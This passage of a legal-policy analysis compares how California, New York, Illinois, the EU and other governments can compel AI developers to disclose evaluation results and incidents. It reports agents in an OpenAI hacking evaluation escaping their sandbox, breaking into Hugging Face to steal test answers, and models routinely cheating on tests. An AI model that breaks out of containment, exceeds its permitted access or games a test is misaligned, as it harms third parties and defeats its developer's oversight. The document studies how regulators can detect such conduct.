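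| Internal-use summary | Large developers | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | OES, in confidence, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Incident report | Every frontier developer | No test results; a short account of what happened | OES, within 15 days of discovery; a suitable authority, within 24 hours, if death or serious injury is imminent |

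SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its own approach to testing in a framework and to follow that framework, but it does not prescribe any test. The framework contains no results. The developer must summarise the assessments it carried out under the framework in a separate transparency report, so the framework determines which results are reported.

The hypothetical developer's model completed 12 of 40 cyber-attack tasks without safeguards and 3 with them. If the developer's framework commits it to testing without safeguards, it must run those tests and summarise the results. If the framework commits it to testing only the finished product, the law may require it to report only the score of 3 out of 40. The law does not define a summary, so even a developer that must test without safeguards might be able to leave out both scores and write only "The model did not reach our threshold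 for dangerous cyber ability". The Legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law does not set a standard format for results.

SB 53 bans misleading statements, much as the FRONTIER Act does. The state could use that ban against a developer who reports "3 of 40" and conceals the 12, but it would first have to find out about the 12.

Officials could easily miss them, because SB 53 allows redactions on much the same terms as the FRONTIER Act but does not require the developer to send the government an unredacted copy of its transparency report. An employee who works on these risks could tell the attorney general about the missing score, and SB 53 prohibits retaliation if the employee reasonably believes the company has violated it.

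The transparency report is also limited to models the developer makes available to others. Giving a model to an outside evaluator or using it in-house does not count as deploying it. For a model that stays inside the company, the state has to rely on the internal-use summaries, which cover any assessment the company made. A company that made none would have nothing to summarise, though it might then be breaking its own framework, which has to describe how it assesses these risks.

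Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That cap is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold for a large developer. The FRONTIER Act would count each day of delay as a new violation, but SB 53 does not. Its penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that concealed a critical safety incident would break the law without owing this penalty.

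### Choices California still has to make

Ziosi and her co-authors identify several decisions that will determine how much the state learns from these disclosures. One is which companies the law should cover. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Under the law, it should favour definitions that outsiders can check and that a company can apply to itself before it begins training. The Legislature would have to make any change.

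SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including thresholds, outside evaluation and the security of model weights, but a company could cover each in a paragraph or a chapter. A vague framework is easier to comply with and harder to enforce. If the invented developer promised only to "conduct appropriate cyber evaluations", the attorney general would struggle to prove that running 40 tasks with safeguards on broke that promise.

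The state also has to decide how OES should sort incoming incident reports, because the law does not specify which ones deserve an urgent response or what that response should be. OES must review developers' reports and, from January 2027, send the Legislature and the governor an annual summary that leaves out company names. It may pass individual reports to other state agencies or the federal government. Two of the Carnegie writers have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in how the state decides, Michael Chen to OES and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic.

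### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53. They say the main differences are that developers must report incidents within 72 hours and include more detail in their frameworks. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced that a new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee developers.

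Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, developers must produce a framework, transparency reports and incident reports much like California's. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site, also lists periodic summaries about internal use. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must start making disclosures to the state on January 1, 2027, but large developers have until January 1, 2028 to meet the framework and audit requirements.

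| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report | Framework, summaries of risk assessments, internal-use summaries, incidents | Much the same, with a more detailed framework | Much the same, plus audit results |
| Who receives incident reports | OES | The state; the Department of Financial Services oversees developers | Reportedly the Illinois Emergency Management Agency |
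| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | Reportedly 72 hours |
| Who checks | The attorney general, after a suspected violation | State officials | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |

The Illinois agency and deadline in the table come from Tech Jacks Solutions, which relied on other reporting and advised companies to check the bill's text.

The main difference between the three laws is that only Illinois requires an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An outside auditor will get access to the company and examine the material behind its summaries. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audit requirement with laws that rely on documents written by the developer.

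The audit verifies that a developer complies with its own safety framework, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. The auditor will not necessarily repeat any tests. If the invented developer had promised to run tests without safeguards, an auditor should find the "12 of 40" and notice if the transparency report had concealed it. If the developer had never promised those tests, it could pass the audit without running them.

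Lawyers disagree about how hard it will be to comply with all three state laws. Levi and colleagues call the laws a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine think they are similar enough to work as a national standard. For incidents, the second view seems more accurate. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. A company that must notify New York within three days will have little reason to take the fifteen days California allows. None of the three deadlines applies to an event outside the definition.

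### Was the Hugging Face breach a critical safety incident?

In July 2026 OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, to test agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and put the agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

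While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they hacked a real company. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI was arguably not required to report this, even though it was a very informative evaluation result.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. One is unauthorised access to, or theft or modification of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The agents' actions fall outside this category because they went after test answers and nobody was hurt. Even the theft of OpenAI's most powerful model would fall outside it if no death or bodily injury resulted. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader version of this category that also counts property damage.

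The law also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk. Autonomous cyberattacks and escaping a developer's control are both types of conduct that qualify, but the harm was far below the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the lack of injuries rules this out as well. People also dispute whether OpenAI lost control, and SB 53 does not define "loss of control". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes a post by Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objected to the phrase. She thought that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward on a task that OpenAI had directed the models to do.

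The last category, deception, is the only one that does not require anyone to come to harm. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents may simply have used every means they had to solve the task, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about evaluations is easier to meet, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a sandbox and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

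They consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy, because the damage was limited and far from mass casualties. This is debatable, since OpenAI itself called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and it involved two of the three kinds of conduct that define catastrophic risk. A state lawyer could make a respectable case that this condition was met but still lose on the deception condition.

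Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials decided the breach did not meet the threshold. Wiener told Pho the state should have kept the original, stricter bill.

Even a compulsory report would have contained little. The OES form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. SB 53 gives OES no power to demand answers to the many other questions Arnold and Llerena raise, including how secure the sandbox was, whether OpenAI's instructions pushed the models towards cheating, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

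The breach might still have reached OES through the internal-use summaries, if OpenAI's risk assessment took it into account. But the law does not define "internal use", so a company could argue that testing a model is different from using it.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) adds that the suit accuses the company of misleading the public. Neither account mentions a claim that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting rules. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. If the case goes ahead, the state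 can demand documents from OpenAI through civil discovery. These could reveal far more about the tests than the OES form, though getting them through a lawsuit is slow.

### How wide should the definition be?

One practical argument for a narrow definition is that models often misbehave in tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that they routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Suppose a model cheats in 0.8% of attempts, the rate that Gray Swan reported for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its developer runs 100,000 attempts a month. If the law required a report each time, OES would receive 800 reports a month about one model. Most would be useless, and staff might overlook an important one. The developer would have to pay people to write the reports, and it might be tempted to monitor its tests less closely to have less to report.

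This is a good reason to leave out routine cheating, but a much weaker reason to wait until someone is injured. A definition could exclude cases where a model fakes a test score and still include those where it breaks into another company's computers. Bonta counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, and 80 short reports would not overwhelm a state agency.

Arnold and Llerena would base the reporting duty on how much the government or the public could learn from an event. Developers would report surprising behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber abilities, and failures of safety or security. These broad categories would require only brief reports, while the narrower categories in today's laws would require longer ones. A company dealing with an emergency could send a short notice first and the details later. Companies could combine and anonymise some reports, so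 that those that look hardest for problems aren't put at a disadvantage for finding them.

Their approach would have caught the Hugging Face breach. But the developer would have to decide what counts as surprising, and a company that wants to stay quiet can always claim that it expected the behaviour. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency write more precise rules and remove types of incident from the reporting requirement once everyone understands them. That would help, provided the agency had staff who knew enough about AI to do it.

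In August OpenAI called for California's SB 53 to cover models under training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It proposed that developers monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach fits this description almost exactly, but a requirement to monitor for such conduct would not necessarily require developers to report it.

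On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that he asked for a definition of critical safety incidents that includes the kind of loss of control seen in the attack. He also asked for advice on having independent bodies verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file.

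The resulting recommendations, released in November, would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require companies to report more kinds of incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state would set baseline standards and license auditors, and might assign them to companies so that developers no longer choose their own. Auditors would test models throughout training and use, and give regulators their findings without redactions, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That last change would matter most for evaluation results, because an auditor with enough access could find the "12 of 40" and report it even if the developer's own framework had never called for the test.

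None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considers onerous, including any that may force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

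The instruction to the Commerce Department does not declare every reporting duty unconstitutional, and a court would have to decide whether SB 53 is. The president also cannot cancel a state law by signing an order. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but the administration needs a statute, or a valid rule made under one, to create the conflict.

Under the order, states with laws the administration considers onerous would also lose access to part of the money in a federal broadband programme. In March 2026 the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework. The FTC's proposed policy statement gives Colorado's AI Act as an example of a law that federal regulation may override.

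The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which is broader than SB 53 and covers AI in decisions such as hiring. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast. A lawsuit can therefore weaken a disclosure law even if the federal government never wins it. California seems less likely to weaken its law, because its governor and governor-elect both want a stronger one.

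In November the Justice Department announced that it had folded the litigation task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force. The new group takes over the old one's staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Its wider remit includes fraud and foreign misuse of AI, but National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that it will also coordinate the department's civil suits over AI. One of its leaders, Stephen Weiss, said that the department wants to strengthen routine reporting on AI's risks, which may make it awkward for the department to argue in court that states cannot require such reports.

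As of early December 2026, SB 53 is in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on January 1. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 account of the federal campaign mentions no suit against any of the three laws and no court ruling that federal law preempts a state AI law. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act or any other statute that would preempt them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

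SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal standard for incident reporting instead of California's, if OES has approved it. OES may approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates California law. If OES approved a voluntary federal guideline, California could therefore enforce it against companies that had opted to follow it, even though the federal government could not.

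## What can the European Union and other governments demand?

The European Union can order a developer to hand over its evaluation results, run its own tests on the model, and fine a company that refuses or gives a misleading answer. These powers come from the EU AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce those rules a year later, and its AI Office handles most of the enforcement. The rules cover any company that puts a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers. South Korea and China also require developers to report some results, but they require less than the EU. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary agreement, and Australia has proposed requirements but not enacted them.

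### Results that a developer must have on file

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write and update technical documentation covering how the model was trained and tested and what the evaluations found. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office or a national regulator on request, but does not have to file it automatically.

Annex XI of the Act lists what the documentation must contain at a minimum. For the most capable models, this includes the evaluation results, the criteria and metrics behind them, and a detailed description of any red-teaming. The developer in the invented example would have to record its scores and much of its method, but Annex XI does not mention transcripts.

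Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The Act presumes this risk once a company has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and carry out and document adversarial tests, according to SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), a copy of the legal text. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Releasing a model as open source does not exempt it from these duties.

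The American state laws let a developer decide whether to test without safeguards. The EU's duty to test closes that gap, because skipping such a test could itself be a violation. The Commission would have to show that a state-of-the-art evaluation includes a test without safeguards, because Article 55 does not list particular tests. Its argument would be fairly strong, since the EU's code of practice already recommends giving evaluators model versions with minimal safeguards where these exist.

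The Act may also cover some models that no customer can use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. A developer that used an unreleased frontier model in-house could therefore have to provide the full documentation, while California would require only a summary. This interpretation comes from a recital to the Act, and recitals guide the courts but do not create duties. A company that used the model only in its San Francisco office would also have a good argument that it had put nothing into service in the EU.

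Under Article 111(3), a provider that placed a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 has until August 2, 2027 to bring it into line with the rules. A company can therefore owe full documentation for its newest model but not yet for an older one it still sells.

### The Model Report

The Code of Practice turns some of these duties into automatic disclosure. Companies that sign its safety chapter must submit a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office before placing a model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The report describes the model and how the company assessed and reduced its systemic risks.

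The Code is much more specific about results than California's SB 53. A signatory must report all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and compare the results with human performance where it can. It must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when testers draw out everything the model can do. The invented developer would therefore have to report both 3 and 12.

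The company must also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. This gives officials some of the raw transcripts. Five drawn at random from the 40 attempts without safeguards would have an 85% chance of including at least one of the 12 successful attacks. Five transcripts would help a specialist judge whether the tasks were realistic, but they would not be enough to check the score.

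A company acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version on time. The AI Office might then get the details only after customers have started using the model.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), states that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

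A company that does not sign the Code, such as Meta, has the same duties under the Act but must show the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". The Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, suggest a gap analysis that compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. A non-signatory does not have to submit a Model Report, so it need not disclose its results until the Commission asks for them. The Commission may then want more detail than it would from a signatory, including about changes to a model throughout its life.

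The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. According to Kodama and Chen, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it must send a final report that analyses the root cause and describes the chain of events. An attack like the one on Hugging Face is more likely to be reportable under the Code than in California, because a cybersecurity breach does not need to injure anyone. The final report would also include some of the information that California's short form leaves out.

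### What a valid request must contain

The Commission's basic tool is the request for information. Under *Article 91*, it can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or for any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. A valid request must:

- state its legal basis and purpose;
- specify the information required;
- set a deadline;
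- mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

The AI Office can choose to start with a "structured dialogue", an informal exchange with the company. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf if the panel needs the information for its work and the request is proportionate.

In the invented example, the AI Office could ask for the technical documentation and expect to find both scores. It could then request all 80 transcripts as additional information, for instance to check whether a broken tool had made the model look less capable. This gives the AI Office an advantage over an investigator at the Federal Trade Commission, who may have to guess which tests exist. A developer could still try to exploit a poorly worded request. If the AI Office asked only about "the released version", the developer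 might answer "3 of 40" and argue that this was complete.

A company's lawyers may send the answer, but the company remains fully responsible for any errors. The Act does not set a minimum time for replying. A company can request an extension before the deadline, and the Commission must consider whether the extra time would harm its investigation.

### The Commission's own tests

If the documents are not enough to show whether a company complies, the AI Office can test the model itself under *Article 92*. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel, without first showing that the company's answers were inadequate. In either case it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

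The Act mentions access to source code and access through an API (a connection that lets software use the model). In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spelled out much wider access. The Commission can demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and tools for inspecting and changing the model's state while it runs. Evaluators can have every level of access the company's own employees have. This would presumably include a helpful-only version if staff already use one, although the regulation does not mention such versions by name.

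The decision requesting access must specify the components, the technical conditions and the deadline. It can also set a minimum connection speed. Without one, a company could technically comply by offering a connection too slow for anyone to finish 40 long tasks. The regulation also prohibits technical restrictions that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

The Commission can make a developer turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do, but only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. With those logs, the developer could learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them. But security teams use logs to detect intruders, so turning them off could make it easier for someone to steal the model's weights. A developer could reasonably propose that a trusted outsider keep the logs instead.

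The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must check whether they share owners, staff or resources with the developer, and whether they have had contracts with the developer or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. These checks protect the experts' independence but may exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, because frontier developers often hire them. A developer can object to an expert, but the objection does not automatically remove the expert.

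These powers have little effect without staff who can use them. The AI Office had 140 employees, including 40 who worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reported that the EU had added 38 people to the office by the time enforcement began. In September the Commission was also building secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, the Commission may depend more on outside experts and the developers' own systems.

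### Orders and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission act on what it learns. It can tell a company to fix its documentation, or to reduce a systemic risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If a company offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

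Oddly, the Commission must evaluate a model before ordering a reduction in systemic risk, but it can order the model withdrawn without an evaluation if that is "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires officials to act proportionately, so a court would probably not let the Commission ban a model just to avoid evaluating it.

In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It must have preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. This power appears in the July regulation but not in Articles 91 to 93 or Article 101 of the Act. A developer whose launch the Commission stopped could argue that the Commission had given itself a power legislators had not granted.

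The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to a company that intentionally or negligently:

- breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models;
- ignores a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- fails to provide access for an evaluation;
- disobeys an order under Article 93.

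A developer can therefore be fined as much for a false answer about a test as for failing to run it. The maximum fine for a developer with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million, whereas California can impose up to $1 million per violation. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. That would be 30% of turnover for a start-up with €50 million, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

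If the hypothetical developer answered a request for all its cyber results with only "3 of 40", the answer would be incomplete and misleading. Even if nobody meant to hide the test without safeguards, the Commission could argue that the company was negligent for not checking its own records.

Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission search a developer's offices or question its staff. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the AI Office has these powers for an AI system built by the same company as the underlying model. A developer's own chatbot could be such a system, so investigating it might help officials learn about the tests of the model. Employees can also contact the AI Office through its confidential whistleblower tool.

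### The first requests, in August 2026

The Commission used these powers less than a month after getting them. On August 26, a spokesman said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, but Borak's earlier report shows that they had already gone out. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, posted about them on LinkedIn on the weekend of August 29, writing that the Commission was ready to take every step necessary to make companies comply (Boursorama, 2026, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*).

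According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of requests. One asked developers about safety and security, independent outside evaluations, and how they monitor models after release. The other, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If Mondaq is right, far fewer than 30 companies may have received the safety questions, although some reports gave the impression that all the companies had.

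The Commission did not name the recipients at first. The spokesman called these "simple requests for information" and said talks with all the companies were continuing, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Companies must still answer, because Article 91 requires a response to requests about general-purpose models and Article 101 penalises failure to give one. The rule for AI systems is different. Mondaq explains that a company may decline to answer a simple request about them but risks a fine if its answer misleads the AI Office.

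In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already told the Commission about their models' attacks on other companies before announcing them publicly, and officials described those briefings as voluntary, Financial Express reported. The new requests require the companies to answer.

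The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls the Commission's requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. On October 11, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies. The requests did not imply that anyone had broken the law, and the Commission had not imposed any penalties. It had not published its questions, so outsiders could not tell whether it had asked for scores and transcripts or only for descriptions of how the companies test their models.

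### How a developer can resist

A developer can challenge the Commission's request as unnecessary or too vague. Article 91 covers only information that the Commission needs to assess compliance, and a company has to know the purpose of the request to judge whether the information is needed. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a request to the German company HeidelbergCement in a competition case. The Commission had sent the company a very long questionnaire more than two years into the investigation, but had described the suspected infringement only in vague terms.

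This defence would not help much against a specific request for the results of 40 cyber tests, because the Act already requires the developer to document them. It would help more against a request for every message employees had ever sent about cybersecurity. Trade secrets are not a good reason to refuse either, since the Act provides for the Commission to receive them and the confidentiality rules in Article 78 protect them.

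Companies also have a limited protection against incriminating themselves, but it covers very little of an evaluation file. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a case about a suspected plastics cartel, the Court of Justice held that a company must hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help prove an infringement, but that the Commission cannot make it admit the infringement. The invented developer would have to answer "How many tasks did the model complete without safeguards?" but could refuse to answer "Why did you fail to carry out an adequate evaluation?" because the second question presupposes that it broke the law.

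Legal privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer. In *AM & S v Commission* (1982), the Court of Justice limited it to communications connected with a company's rights of defence and to independent lawyers who may practise in a member state. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), it confirmed that in-house lawyers do not qualify. If an American developer's in-house lawyer wrote a memo about the 12 successful attacks to give legal advice, the memo could be privileged in the United States yet unprotected from the Commission. Sending the transcripts to an outside law firm would not by itself make them privileged.

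The courts developed these rules in competition cases and would probably apply them to the AI Act too, because the rules rest on general rights of defence. But the Commission's powers over AI are too new for the courts to have settled the details, and the July regulation does not mention privilege or self-incrimination.

The Act includes some procedural protections. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the Act gives model providers the rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on product surveillance. Under these rights, the regulator must state the exact grounds for a decision and, except in urgent cases, give the provider at least ten working days to comment before making it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents that the findings mention,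 with other companies' business secrets removed. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each new request restarts this period, normally up to a maximum of ten years.

A company can also ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision, usually within two months of receiving it. The Commission must use a formal decision to demand access to a model, so a company can clearly challenge that demand. Article 91 refers only to a "request", so the Commission might argue that a company has to wait for a fine before it can sue. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the duty to answer and the penalty for refusing.

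A developer that challenges the demand in court must still hand over the results while the case continues, or risk a fine, unless a judge suspends the demand. A later victory could prevent the Commission from using the documents, but officials would already have read them. If the developer challenges a fine, the Court can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### South Korea, China, the United Kingdom and Australia

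| Country | Must a developer hand over results? | What happens if it refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes, the results of its safety measures for the largest models | The government can order it to comply, then impose a small fine |
| China | Yes, a security assessment for many public services | It may be unable to launch, or the government can suspend the service |
| United Kingdom | No general duty | No penalty, unless another law covers the information |
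| Australia | No frontier AI duty in force | No penalty under the proposals |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, comes closest to the EU model. Article 32 covers AI systems trained with more computing power than a threshold, which a presidential decree sets at 10^26 operations. The decree also adds further conditions. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for safety incidents, and submit the results of these measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The submission may not include test results, since a company might describe its risk assessment but leave out a score such as "12 of 40".

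If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, send inspectors and order the company to correct the problem. A company that disobeys the order can be fined up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The Act sets no separate fine for failing to submit the results, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer would hardly notice such a sum, so the inspections and bad publicity are probably better deterrents.

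China requires evaluation results before many services launch. Its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the authorities review the assessment before allowing a launch.

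The Chinese government's technical standard for these assessments is more precise about scores than any of the American laws. Testers must draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The tests mostly concern the content of answers, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. They need not include anything like the invented developer's 40 tasks, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

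Article 19 of the Chinese measures also requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give officials technical help. Depending on the law that applies, refusal can lead to a warning, an order to correct the problem or suspension of the service. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they can miss models that are only used internally.

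The British government announced in July 2024 that it would place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but the AI Security Institute still has no statutory power to demand results or access, so it relies on developers' consent. A company that refuses would not be fined, though it might lose the goodwill of officials and the institute's free expertise.

Other British regulators can compel some information. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand documents from services covered by the Online Safety Act, and the Information Commissioner can demand them when enforcing data protection law. The regulators might use these powers to obtain the results of tests of whether a chatbot protects children or leaks personal data, but the powers are poorly suited to obtaining results on whether a model can attack a power company.

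In a September 2024 paper, the Australian government proposed ten compulsory "guardrails" for high-risk AI and advanced general-purpose models, including duties to test models and keep records that outsiders could use to check compliance. It left open whether to change existing laws or pass a new AI act, and what the penalties would be. In its December 2025 National AI Plan, the government moved away from a separate AI act, relying on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. Any new proposal would need to become law before the government could use it to make a developer hand over its results.

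## When does the First Amendment forbid a law that makes companies publish facts?

A developer that resists the European Commission argues mostly about procedure, but in the United States it can also argue that an order to publish violates its right to free speech. The First Amendment protects companies as well as people, and it protects the decision to stay silent. American governments still make companies publish many facts, such as the sugar in a drink or the fuel economy of a car. Whether a court upholds such a law usually depends on which of three tests it applies, and that choice has become harder to predict.

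### Why an order to publish counts as compelled speech

In the classic compelled-speech case, *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a state could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag. The Court later extended this protection to statements of fact. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it struck down a North Carolina requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of the money they had raised over the past year had reached the charities. The Court reasoned that forcing speakers to add something changes the content of what they say, even if the addition is a true number. It suggested that the state could publish the figures itself from the forms that fundraisers had to file.

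When a government makes a company publish information about its products, it regulates the company's speech, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. Because such a law dictates the content of that speech, courts start from the strictest test and look for a reason to apply a more lenient one, usually that the speech is commercial.

### Choosing between the three tests

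Suppose a state orders electric bike makers to publish how many of their batteries caught fire last year, whether they are doing enough to prevent fires, and whether they think trains should carry electric bikes. A court would ask up to three questions about each of these disclosures.

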